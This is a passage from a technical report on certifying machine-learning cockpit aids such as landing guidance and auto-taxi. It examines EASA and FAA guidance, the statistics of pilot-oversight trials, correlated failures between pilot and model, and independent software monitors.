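|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 36 | 8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if all 36 pilots caught the error, the true miss rate could still be 80 times the target. To show that it had met the target, the manufacturer would need about 3,000 pilots with no misses, or about 4,700 with one. SafeTeam allowed 15 minutes per scenario, and at that rate 3,000 runs would take 750 hours in the simulator.

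Planting several errors in each pilot's flights adds some evidence, but the results are not independent, because a pilot who trusts the assistant too much is likely to miss more than one. If 30 pilots each faced 10 errors and the correlation between one pilot's results was 0.2, the 300 results would be equivalent to only about 107 independent ones, and the bound would be 2.8% instead of 1%. Frequent errors would also make pilots even more alert than they already are in a trial.

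Online studies can reach more people than simulator trials. *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype* (Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz) reports an online study of an assistant for choosing an alternate airport. This method could work well for judging a list of airports, but a pilot at a desk does not have to fly the aircraft or answer the radio at the same time.

Comparing crews with and without an assistant takes fewer pilots if the effect is large, as it was with LISA, but detecting a smaller improvement takes far more. If each crew faced one error, and 90% of crews alone caught it compared with 95% of crews with an assistant, researchers would need about 435 crews in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial with 20 crews in each group would probably find no significant effect, even though the assistant halved the number of missed errors.

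## Whether pilot oversight can count in the safety case for machine learning

A manufacturer that puts a machine-learning model in a cockpit has to assess what happens when the model is wrong. If the manufacturer may count on the pilot to notice the error, it has less to prove about the model itself. Trials with a few dozen pilots cannot measure how often pilots would notice, so regulators have to decide how much reliance on pilots to accept without a measured rate.

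### EASA's limits on machine-learning components

In Issue 2 of its concept paper, EASA wants systems with machine learning to operate at least as safely as systems developed with existing methods. It keeps the principles of the safety assessment and adds steps to address the uncertainty that comes with a trained model.

EASA also sets initial limits on where companies may use machine learning. Most of its guidance concerns supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on labelled examples, such as photographs with the runway marked. EASA will accept components built this way only at assurance level C or below. This excludes levels A and B, which normally correspond to catastrophic and hazardous failure conditions. For unsupervised learning, in which the model looks for patterns in unlabelled data, the limit is level D. EASA set these limits because it has little operational experience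 with its guidance and because nobody has yet worked out an accepted way to meet some of the hardest objectives. It plans to revisit them as experience grows.

ARP4754 allows an item to be developed to a lower level when an independent part protects against its errors. EASA also does not accept this reduction for items inside a machine-learning component, which includes the model and the conventional software that prepares its input and processes its output. A manufacturer therefore cannot add a simple filter to the component and then develop the model less rigorously. If a system has several machine-learning components, each may still have its own level.

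The guidance is not binding, but EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. These are requirements a regulator writes for a particular design when existing rules do not cover a new feature.

### Estimating how often a model is wrong

EASA wants machine learning to have both an assurance level and a failure rate, while conventional software has only an assurance level. The manufacturer has to measure the model's performance in a way that yields a probability for each type of failure that matters to safety.

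EASA outlines one way to do this. For a model that finds the runway in a camera image, the work might go as follows:

1. Engineers define exactly what goes into the model and what comes out.
2. They list how it can fail, for instance by finding no runway, marking a taxiway, or placing the runway too far to one side.
3. They choose a measure and a threshold, such as a sideways error of more than 20 metres.
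4. They count how often the model exceeds the threshold, and convert the count into a probability.
5. They add a margin because the model may do worse on images it has not seen. The difference between its performance on the development data and on new data is called the generalisation gap.
6. They work out how the conventional software that processes the model's output changes the result.
7. They look for conditions in which large errors cluster, and change the design or limit its use.
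8. They set safety requirements based on these results.

Suppose the model exceeds the threshold on 6 approaches in 100,000 in the development data, and the gap adds at most another 4 in 100,000. The safety assessment would then use 10 in 100,000, or 1 in 10,000. EASA warns that such figures are averages and acknowledges that connecting them to a safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

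The estimate is valid only within the operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers designed the component. A dirty lens or unusual weather can take the model outside this domain. EASA expects the system to detect this and keep the operation safe. Detection is fairly simple when the inputs are a few numbers, such as speed and temperature, but much harder with images. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean explored one technique that estimates whether an image is unlike the training data. When conditions exceed what the whole system can handle, EASA expects alerts and procedures, so the crew have a role once the system has warned them.

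### What crew credit would change

The safety assessment chapter of Issue 2 neither allows nor forbids credit for a pilot's oversight of a model. EASA wants to stay as close as possible to existing methods and refers manufacturers to the existing standards, ARP4754 and ARP4761. A manufacturer could reasonably infer that the usual credit for the crew applies.

Because of the limits on assurance levels, credit for pilot oversight could determine whether the model is allowed on the aircraft. Suppose the runway-finding model guides a small aircraft to one side of the runway. If nobody notices, the aircraft lands on the grass and a few people are seriously injured. This is a hazardous condition, so its probability must stay below 10⁻⁷ per flight hour and the model would normally need level B, which EASA would not accept at first for machine learning. If the manufacturer may assume that the pilot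 notices and goes around, the failure only adds slightly to the pilot's work. Engineers could then grade it as minor, with a limit of about 10⁻³ per flight hour and level D.

Crediting pilots with catching a model's errors can lower the severity grade of a failure condition, and therefore the assurance level the model must meet, even though the model and its error rate stay the same. EASA's ban on level reductions would not prevent this, because the grade changes before anyone assigns a level. Boeing's "major" grade for MCAS similarly made a single sensor acceptable.

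EASA has a separate set of measures, called AI safety risk mitigation, for the risk that remains when engineers cannot fully explain or verify a model. EASA does not allow these measures to compensate for gaps in the safety assessment. A manufacturer that presented pilot oversight as one of these measures would still have to complete the assessment.

EASA's later documents develop the framework, but its public summaries do not settle whether pilot oversight can count in the safety case. In its summary of NPA 2025-07, EASA gives the aim of maintaining the current level of safety but does not address credit for oversight. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the proposal was still awaiting EASA's responses to comments in September 2026. A rule on crew credit seems to fit more naturally in the planned second proposal, which covers individual fields of aviation.

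Proposed Issue 03 does change the position on level reductions. According to mefby, EASA proposes to recognise a "net safety benefit", under which an AI system's required assurance level could fall by one if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take the level below a set minimum, and a dedicated EASA board would decide on it. The reasoning is that certification has traditionally considered the effects of a system's failure without giving it credit for the accidents it prevents.

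Mefby does not mention pilot oversight as a reason for the reduction. Oversight could still matter indirectly, because the benefit of a system that advises pilots depends on what they do with the advice. A manufacturer would have to measure that benefit with pilots using the system, since the model's accuracy alone would not establish it.

### The FAA's four categories of automation

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) links the pilot's role to reliability more directly. It covers aircraft from airliners to drones, and the FAA offers it as a first step towards requirements for particular uses. The FAA classifies each automated task separately, because a term such as "autonomous aircraft" is too broad to determine what must be proven about a system.

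| Category | Can the automation perform the task? | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot perform the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it helps the pilot | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes, though perhaps not in all conditions | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes, in all possible conditions | No | No |

With supervised automation, the pilot must be able to recognise undesired behaviour and correct it or take over. The FAA says a system's category is a significant factor in setting reliability requirements, though it gives no figures. It distinguishes between integrity (the system does not give wrong outputs) and availability (it works when needed).

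The definitions suggest different requirements for each type of automation. If supervised automation stops working, the pilot can take over, so availability matters less. Its wrong outputs are also less dangerous if the pilot catches them. Nobody monitors alternative automation, so it has to avoid dangerous errors by itself, but a pilot can still do the task when it is unavailable. Autonomous automation needs both high integrity and high availability, because no one can take over from it.

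Suppose that a dangerous error in some task must not go uncorrected more than once in 10 million flight hours. If a supervising pilot misses 1 error in 1,000, the automation can make one error every 10,000 hours and still meet this limit. Without supervision, it can make only one every 10 million hours. Supervision therefore allows the automation an error rate 1,000 times higher, provided that the pilot catches errors as reliably as the calculation assumes.

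The FAA gives several reasons to doubt that pilots will oversee automation reliably. They may rely on it too much and may lose the skills they need when it is unavailable. Traditional failure assessments also do not consider the range of pilot behaviour and performance. The FAA therefore expects the designer to decide the pilot's role and ensure that a qualified pilot can perform it. If a task is called "supervised", the pilot has a duty to monitor it, but the manufacturer still has to show that the monitoring works.

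The number of tasks one pilot supervises also matters. The FAA warns that the combined complexity of the automated tasks can become a significant risk, because the pilot has to predict what the systems will do early enough to intervene. A pilot who supervises an automatic descent and an automatic radio well separately might miss an error in one while dealing with the other. A manufacturer that assessed each task separately could therefore count the same pilot's attention twice.

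The two regulators also use different language. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA treats automation as a tool and advises against words such as "teaming" and "assistant", which can mislead people about what a system can do. The FAA also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and proposes to introduce AI in small steps. In practice this is close to EASA's approach of starting with frozen models and less critical functions.

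### The industry standard still to come

Both regulators rely on industry standards for detailed methods, and the main one for machine learning was still unpublished in mid-2026. EUROCAE, a European standards organisation, and SAE International are writing it under the numbers ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) describes the draft as a process standard for developing aviation products that use AI and getting them approved. The consultation ran from August to mid-September 2025. According to ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), slides from a June 2026 workshop on software for safety-critical systems, publication was planned for the end of 2026.

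EASA expects this work to supply some of the missing ways to meet its objectives, so better methods could help raise the limit above level C. But a development process mainly produces evidence about the component. Collecting images and training a model carefully does not show whether a pilot will notice when the model marks the wrong strip of tarmac.

### What pilots would have to catch in two systems

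EASA's use cases show how much the pilot's task can vary. One is Daedalean's visual landing guidance system, intended for small aircraft in daylight and good visibility. A neural network finds the runway in images from a forward-facing camera, and the system shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct path. The other is Boeing's auto-taxi system, which moves an aircraft on the ground. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, the crew monitor it and can override or disconnect it at any time.

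The comparison below uses typical speeds to illustrate the difference.

| | Visual landing guidance | Auto-taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Errors to catch | Guidance towards a taxiway, to one side of the runway, or short of it | A wrong turn, an obstacle, or a missed stopping point before a runway |
| What the pilot can compare with | The view ahead and other instruments | The view ahead, the airport map and the controller's instructions |
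| How the pilot can recover | Ignore the guidance or go around | Brake |
| Time or distance | About 51 seconds for the last nautical mile at 70 knots | About 50 metres to stop at 15 knots, including four seconds to react |

A pilot who is unsure can stop the aircraft, which makes the auto-taxi system seem safer to supervise. Stopping is enough after a wrong turn on an empty taxiway, but not if the aircraft is 20 metres from another one or has already entered a runway where someone is landing. Pilots also run checklists and talk to controllers while taxiing, so their attention may be elsewhere when the system makes a mistake.

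The landing system leaves the pilot in control of the approach, with a clear view of the runway. A pilot would probably notice guidance towards a taxiway 75 metres to one side, but an error along the approach path is much harder to see. Suppose the model places the runway 150 metres too close. One nautical mile from the false touchdown point, the aircraft is on a path of 3 degrees to that point and about 2.8 degrees to the real one. Few pilots could detect a difference of 0.2 degrees by eye, but the aircraft would touch down 150 metres early, possibly before the runway.

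Pilot oversight of the same system can therefore protect well against one error and hardly at all against another, even though the pilot has the same authority to override the system in both cases. Protection also depends on the weather, because the pilot's view is an independent check only if the pilot can see. That check is weakest in poor visibility, when a landing aid would be most useful.

### When the pilot and the model fail together

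Suppose a manufacturer wants to approve a landing aid of this kind for use in poorer visibility as well. All the figures in this example are invented:

- The model gives misleading guidance on 1 approach in 10,000.
- The aircraft makes one approach per flight hour, so the error rate is 10⁻⁴ per flight hour.
- An error that the pilot misses is hazardous and may occur at most 10⁻⁷ times per flight hour.
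- The pilot may therefore miss 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻³ of the errors, or 1 in 1,000.

The manufacturer plants errors in a very large, random selection of simulated approaches and finds that pilots miss exactly 1 in 1,000 of the errors. The design appears to meet the limit.

But suppose that visibility is poor on 1 approach in 100. Pilots miss 1 error in 10 in these conditions and almost none in clear weather, which gives the measured average of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The model also makes all its errors in poor visibility. It misleads pilots on 1 in 100 of those approaches, which is still 1 in 10,000 overall. The rate of missed errors is then:

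0.01 (poor visibility) × 0.01 (the model misleads) × 0.1 (the pilot misses it) = 10⁻⁵

This is 100 times the limit, although both measured averages were correct. The manufacturer was wrong to multiply them, because that is valid only if the model's errors and the pilot's are independent. The table shows how the result depends on how many of the model's errors occur in poor visibility.

| Share of the model's errors that occur in poor visibility | Missed errors per flight hour | Compared with the limit |
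|---|---|---|
| 1%, the same as the share of approaches | 10⁻⁷ | Equal |
| 10% | 10⁻⁶ | 10 times |
| 50% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 50 times |
| 100% | 10⁻⁵ | 100 times |

Even a moderate tendency for the pilot and the system to fail in the same conditions removes most of the protection that pilot oversight provides. Fog is an obvious cause because it affects both the camera and the pilot's eyes. Low sun, snow on the runway and unfamiliar airports could have a similar effect.

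EASA already asks manufacturers that duplicate a function to make it more reliable to check that the two versions have uncorrelated errors. It also asks engineers to identify the conditions in which a model's errors cluster. The same checks would make sense for a pilot and a model, with the pilot's miss rate measured in the conditions where the model does badly.

A small trial could not show that pilots miss only 1 error in 1,000, but it could provide evidence against that rate. If pilots miss 1 error in 10 in poor visibility, a trial with 30 pilots in those conditions has a 96% chance of revealing at least one miss. A single miss among the 30 would be strong evidence that the true rate is higher than 1 in 1,000. The manufacturer could then limit the system to clear weather, cut the model's error rate a hundredfold, or add another safeguard.

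### Whether existing crew credit should carry over

Pilots already receive credit for handling conventional failures, and it seems inconsistent to refuse it only because a system uses machine learning. If a conventional landing aid and one that uses machine learning both guide an aircraft 75 metres to the left, in the same weather and with the same display, the pilot is equally likely to notice either error. If the rules allow credit for the first and not for the second, the machine-learning aid has to be safer than the conventional one, which is more than EASA's standard requires.

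Refusing all credit for pilot oversight could also give manufacturers less reason to pay for displays that make the model's errors visible, or for training pilots in how it fails. They might even abandon a system that would have prevented accidents.

A model's errors may not meet the conditions for crew credit, the first of which is adequate warning. Conventional equipment can often detect a missing signal or a disagreement between two sensors and alert the crew. But a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence while every component is working. The FAA accepts the aircraft's own behaviour as a warning, but the aircraft behaves normally when it follows a smooth path to the wrong place.

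Pilots would also have little experience of such errors. If one occurred in every 10,000 approaches, a pilot who makes 200 approaches a year would see one about every 50 years. Almost all of the pilot's experience with the system would be a reason to trust it. The experiments on automation bias found that people with a usually reliable aid often missed events that it failed to report.

Training could help, but it is harder to design than training for a conventional failure. A loss of hydraulic power has recognisable symptoms and a procedure. A vision model might go wrong because of a shadow, fresh paint or a road beside the airport, and its developers may not have anticipated the combination that causes the error. An instructor can teach pilots to compare the guidance with other instruments, but this helps only if they have time to do it and keep doing it after hundreds of uneventful approaches.

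Conventional software can have these problems too. MCAS was conventional software, and pilots received no message that a false sensor reading had activated it. Pilots would also notice some machine learning errors at once, such as the runway symbol disappearing from the display. Regulators would therefore do better to apply the existing conditions strictly to each type of error than to accept or reject oversight as a whole. In the landing example, a manufacturer might earn credit for pilot oversight of a large sideways error in daylight, but not of guidance that leads 150 metres short in haze.

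EASA has made a similar distinction for AI tools that approved organisations use in work such as design or maintenance. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need qualification if people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check. A pilot would come close to this standard of verification by comparing each runway position with another source, but not by glancing at the display while holding general responsibility for the approach.

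Much of the public discussion concerns authority instead. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants human operators to remain the only decision-making authority, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Ryan reports that Kairós Aeroespacial, which makes the decision aid FOR-DEC AI, says that "the pilot remains the decision-maker" and that crews can trace the software's reasoning. These commitments establish who decides and who can be held responsible, but a pilot with complete authority can still accept a wrong recommendation. Being able to trace the reasoning may make that more likely if the reasoning looks sound.

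In the landing example, giving the pilot full credit removes the hazardous outcome from the calculation, and giving no credit puts the design at 1,000 times the limit. As with the cabin pressure design, a regulator could instead ask how reliable the pilot would have to be for the design to meet the limit. Because EASA wants an estimated error rate for the model, the manufacturer could calculate the required reliability for each condition, and the regulator could refuse credit where it is implausible.

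### Independent monitors

A manufacturer can avoid much of this uncertainty by adding a monitor outside the machine-learning component. For the landing aid, conventional software could compare the model's estimate of the runway's position with one calculated from satellite navigation and a runway database. If the two differed by more than 30 metres, the system could remove the guidance and alert the pilot, or begin a go-around automatically.

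Suppose the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of the model's errors in any visibility. The rate of undetected errors is then 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, which meets the limit if the system goes around automatically and reliably. The pilot's vigilance would add protection but would not be needed to meet the limit.

Engineers can also test a monitor far more thoroughly than they can test pilots. A computer can replay thousands of approaches with planted errors, and the monitor behaves the same in a test as in service. But if real errors are smaller or develop more slowly than the planted ones, the monitor may miss more of them than it did in testing.

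A monitor could also allow the model to have a lower assurance level. For a hazardous condition, ARP4754 allows two independent parts to be at level C each, or one at level B and the other as low as level D. The monitor could therefore be at level B and the model at level C, which is within EASA's initial limit. EASA's ban on reductions applies to items within a machine-learning component, so a separate monitor might be acceptable, but a manufacturer would need to agree on this with EASA early.

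A less effective monitor can still help the pilot by warning of errors that would otherwise be silent. Suppose it catches 99% of the model's errors. In poor visibility, where pilots miss 1 silent error in 10, they would miss 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ silent errors per flight hour. If pilots also failed to respond to 1 alert in 1,000, that would add almost another 10⁻⁷, bringing the total to about twice the limit. But the usual method allows the analyst to assume that the crew always respond to an adequate alert, which would remove the second contribution, and the design would just comply.

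If the monitor gave a false alarm on 1 approach in 1,000, there would be about ten false alarms for every real error, and pilots might start to ignore its alarms. An automatic go-around would prevent that, but false alarms would then cause unnecessary go-arounds, each with a small risk.

The monitor also has to be independent in practice. A second neural network trained on the same images would probably have trouble with the same fog. Satellite navigation does not depend on visibility, but interference can disable it, and an error in the runway database could make the monitor reject correct guidance.

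Some functions have no simple independent check. Software can detect that an auto-taxi system has left its assigned route by comparing its position with a map, but it needs another sensor to find a vehicle that is not on the map. When a system recommends a diversion airport, software can check the fuel, runway length and closure notices, but it cannot easily judge which of two acceptable airports is better in a medical emergency. In such cases the pilot, who at least has several minutes to think, has to provide more of the protection.

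### Checking the assumption in service

EASA wants manufacturers to keep testing their assumptions after approval. They have to decide in advance what data to record, which metrics to track and what values should trigger action. EASA mainly wants to know whether the aircraft still operates in the conditions engineers designed the model for. The same records could show whether pilots catch the model's errors.

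To count pilot oversight in the safety case, engineers would need to find the errors that nobody reported, which are the most important cases. After each flight, they could compare the model's recorded runway position with the aircraft's actual track and check whether the pilot had corrected the path.

According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 also allows for "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real flights to collect data. If pilots do not see the output, these flights can improve the estimate of the model's error rate but provide no evidence of how pilots respond to its errors.

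Even a good monitoring programme would take time. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each making 1,000 approaches a year, would have about ten misleading approaches annually at the assumed rate. If pilots missed 1 in 10, three years of records would very probably reveal it. The same fleet would need about 300 years to collect the 3,000 errors without a miss that would support a miss rate of 1 in 1,000.
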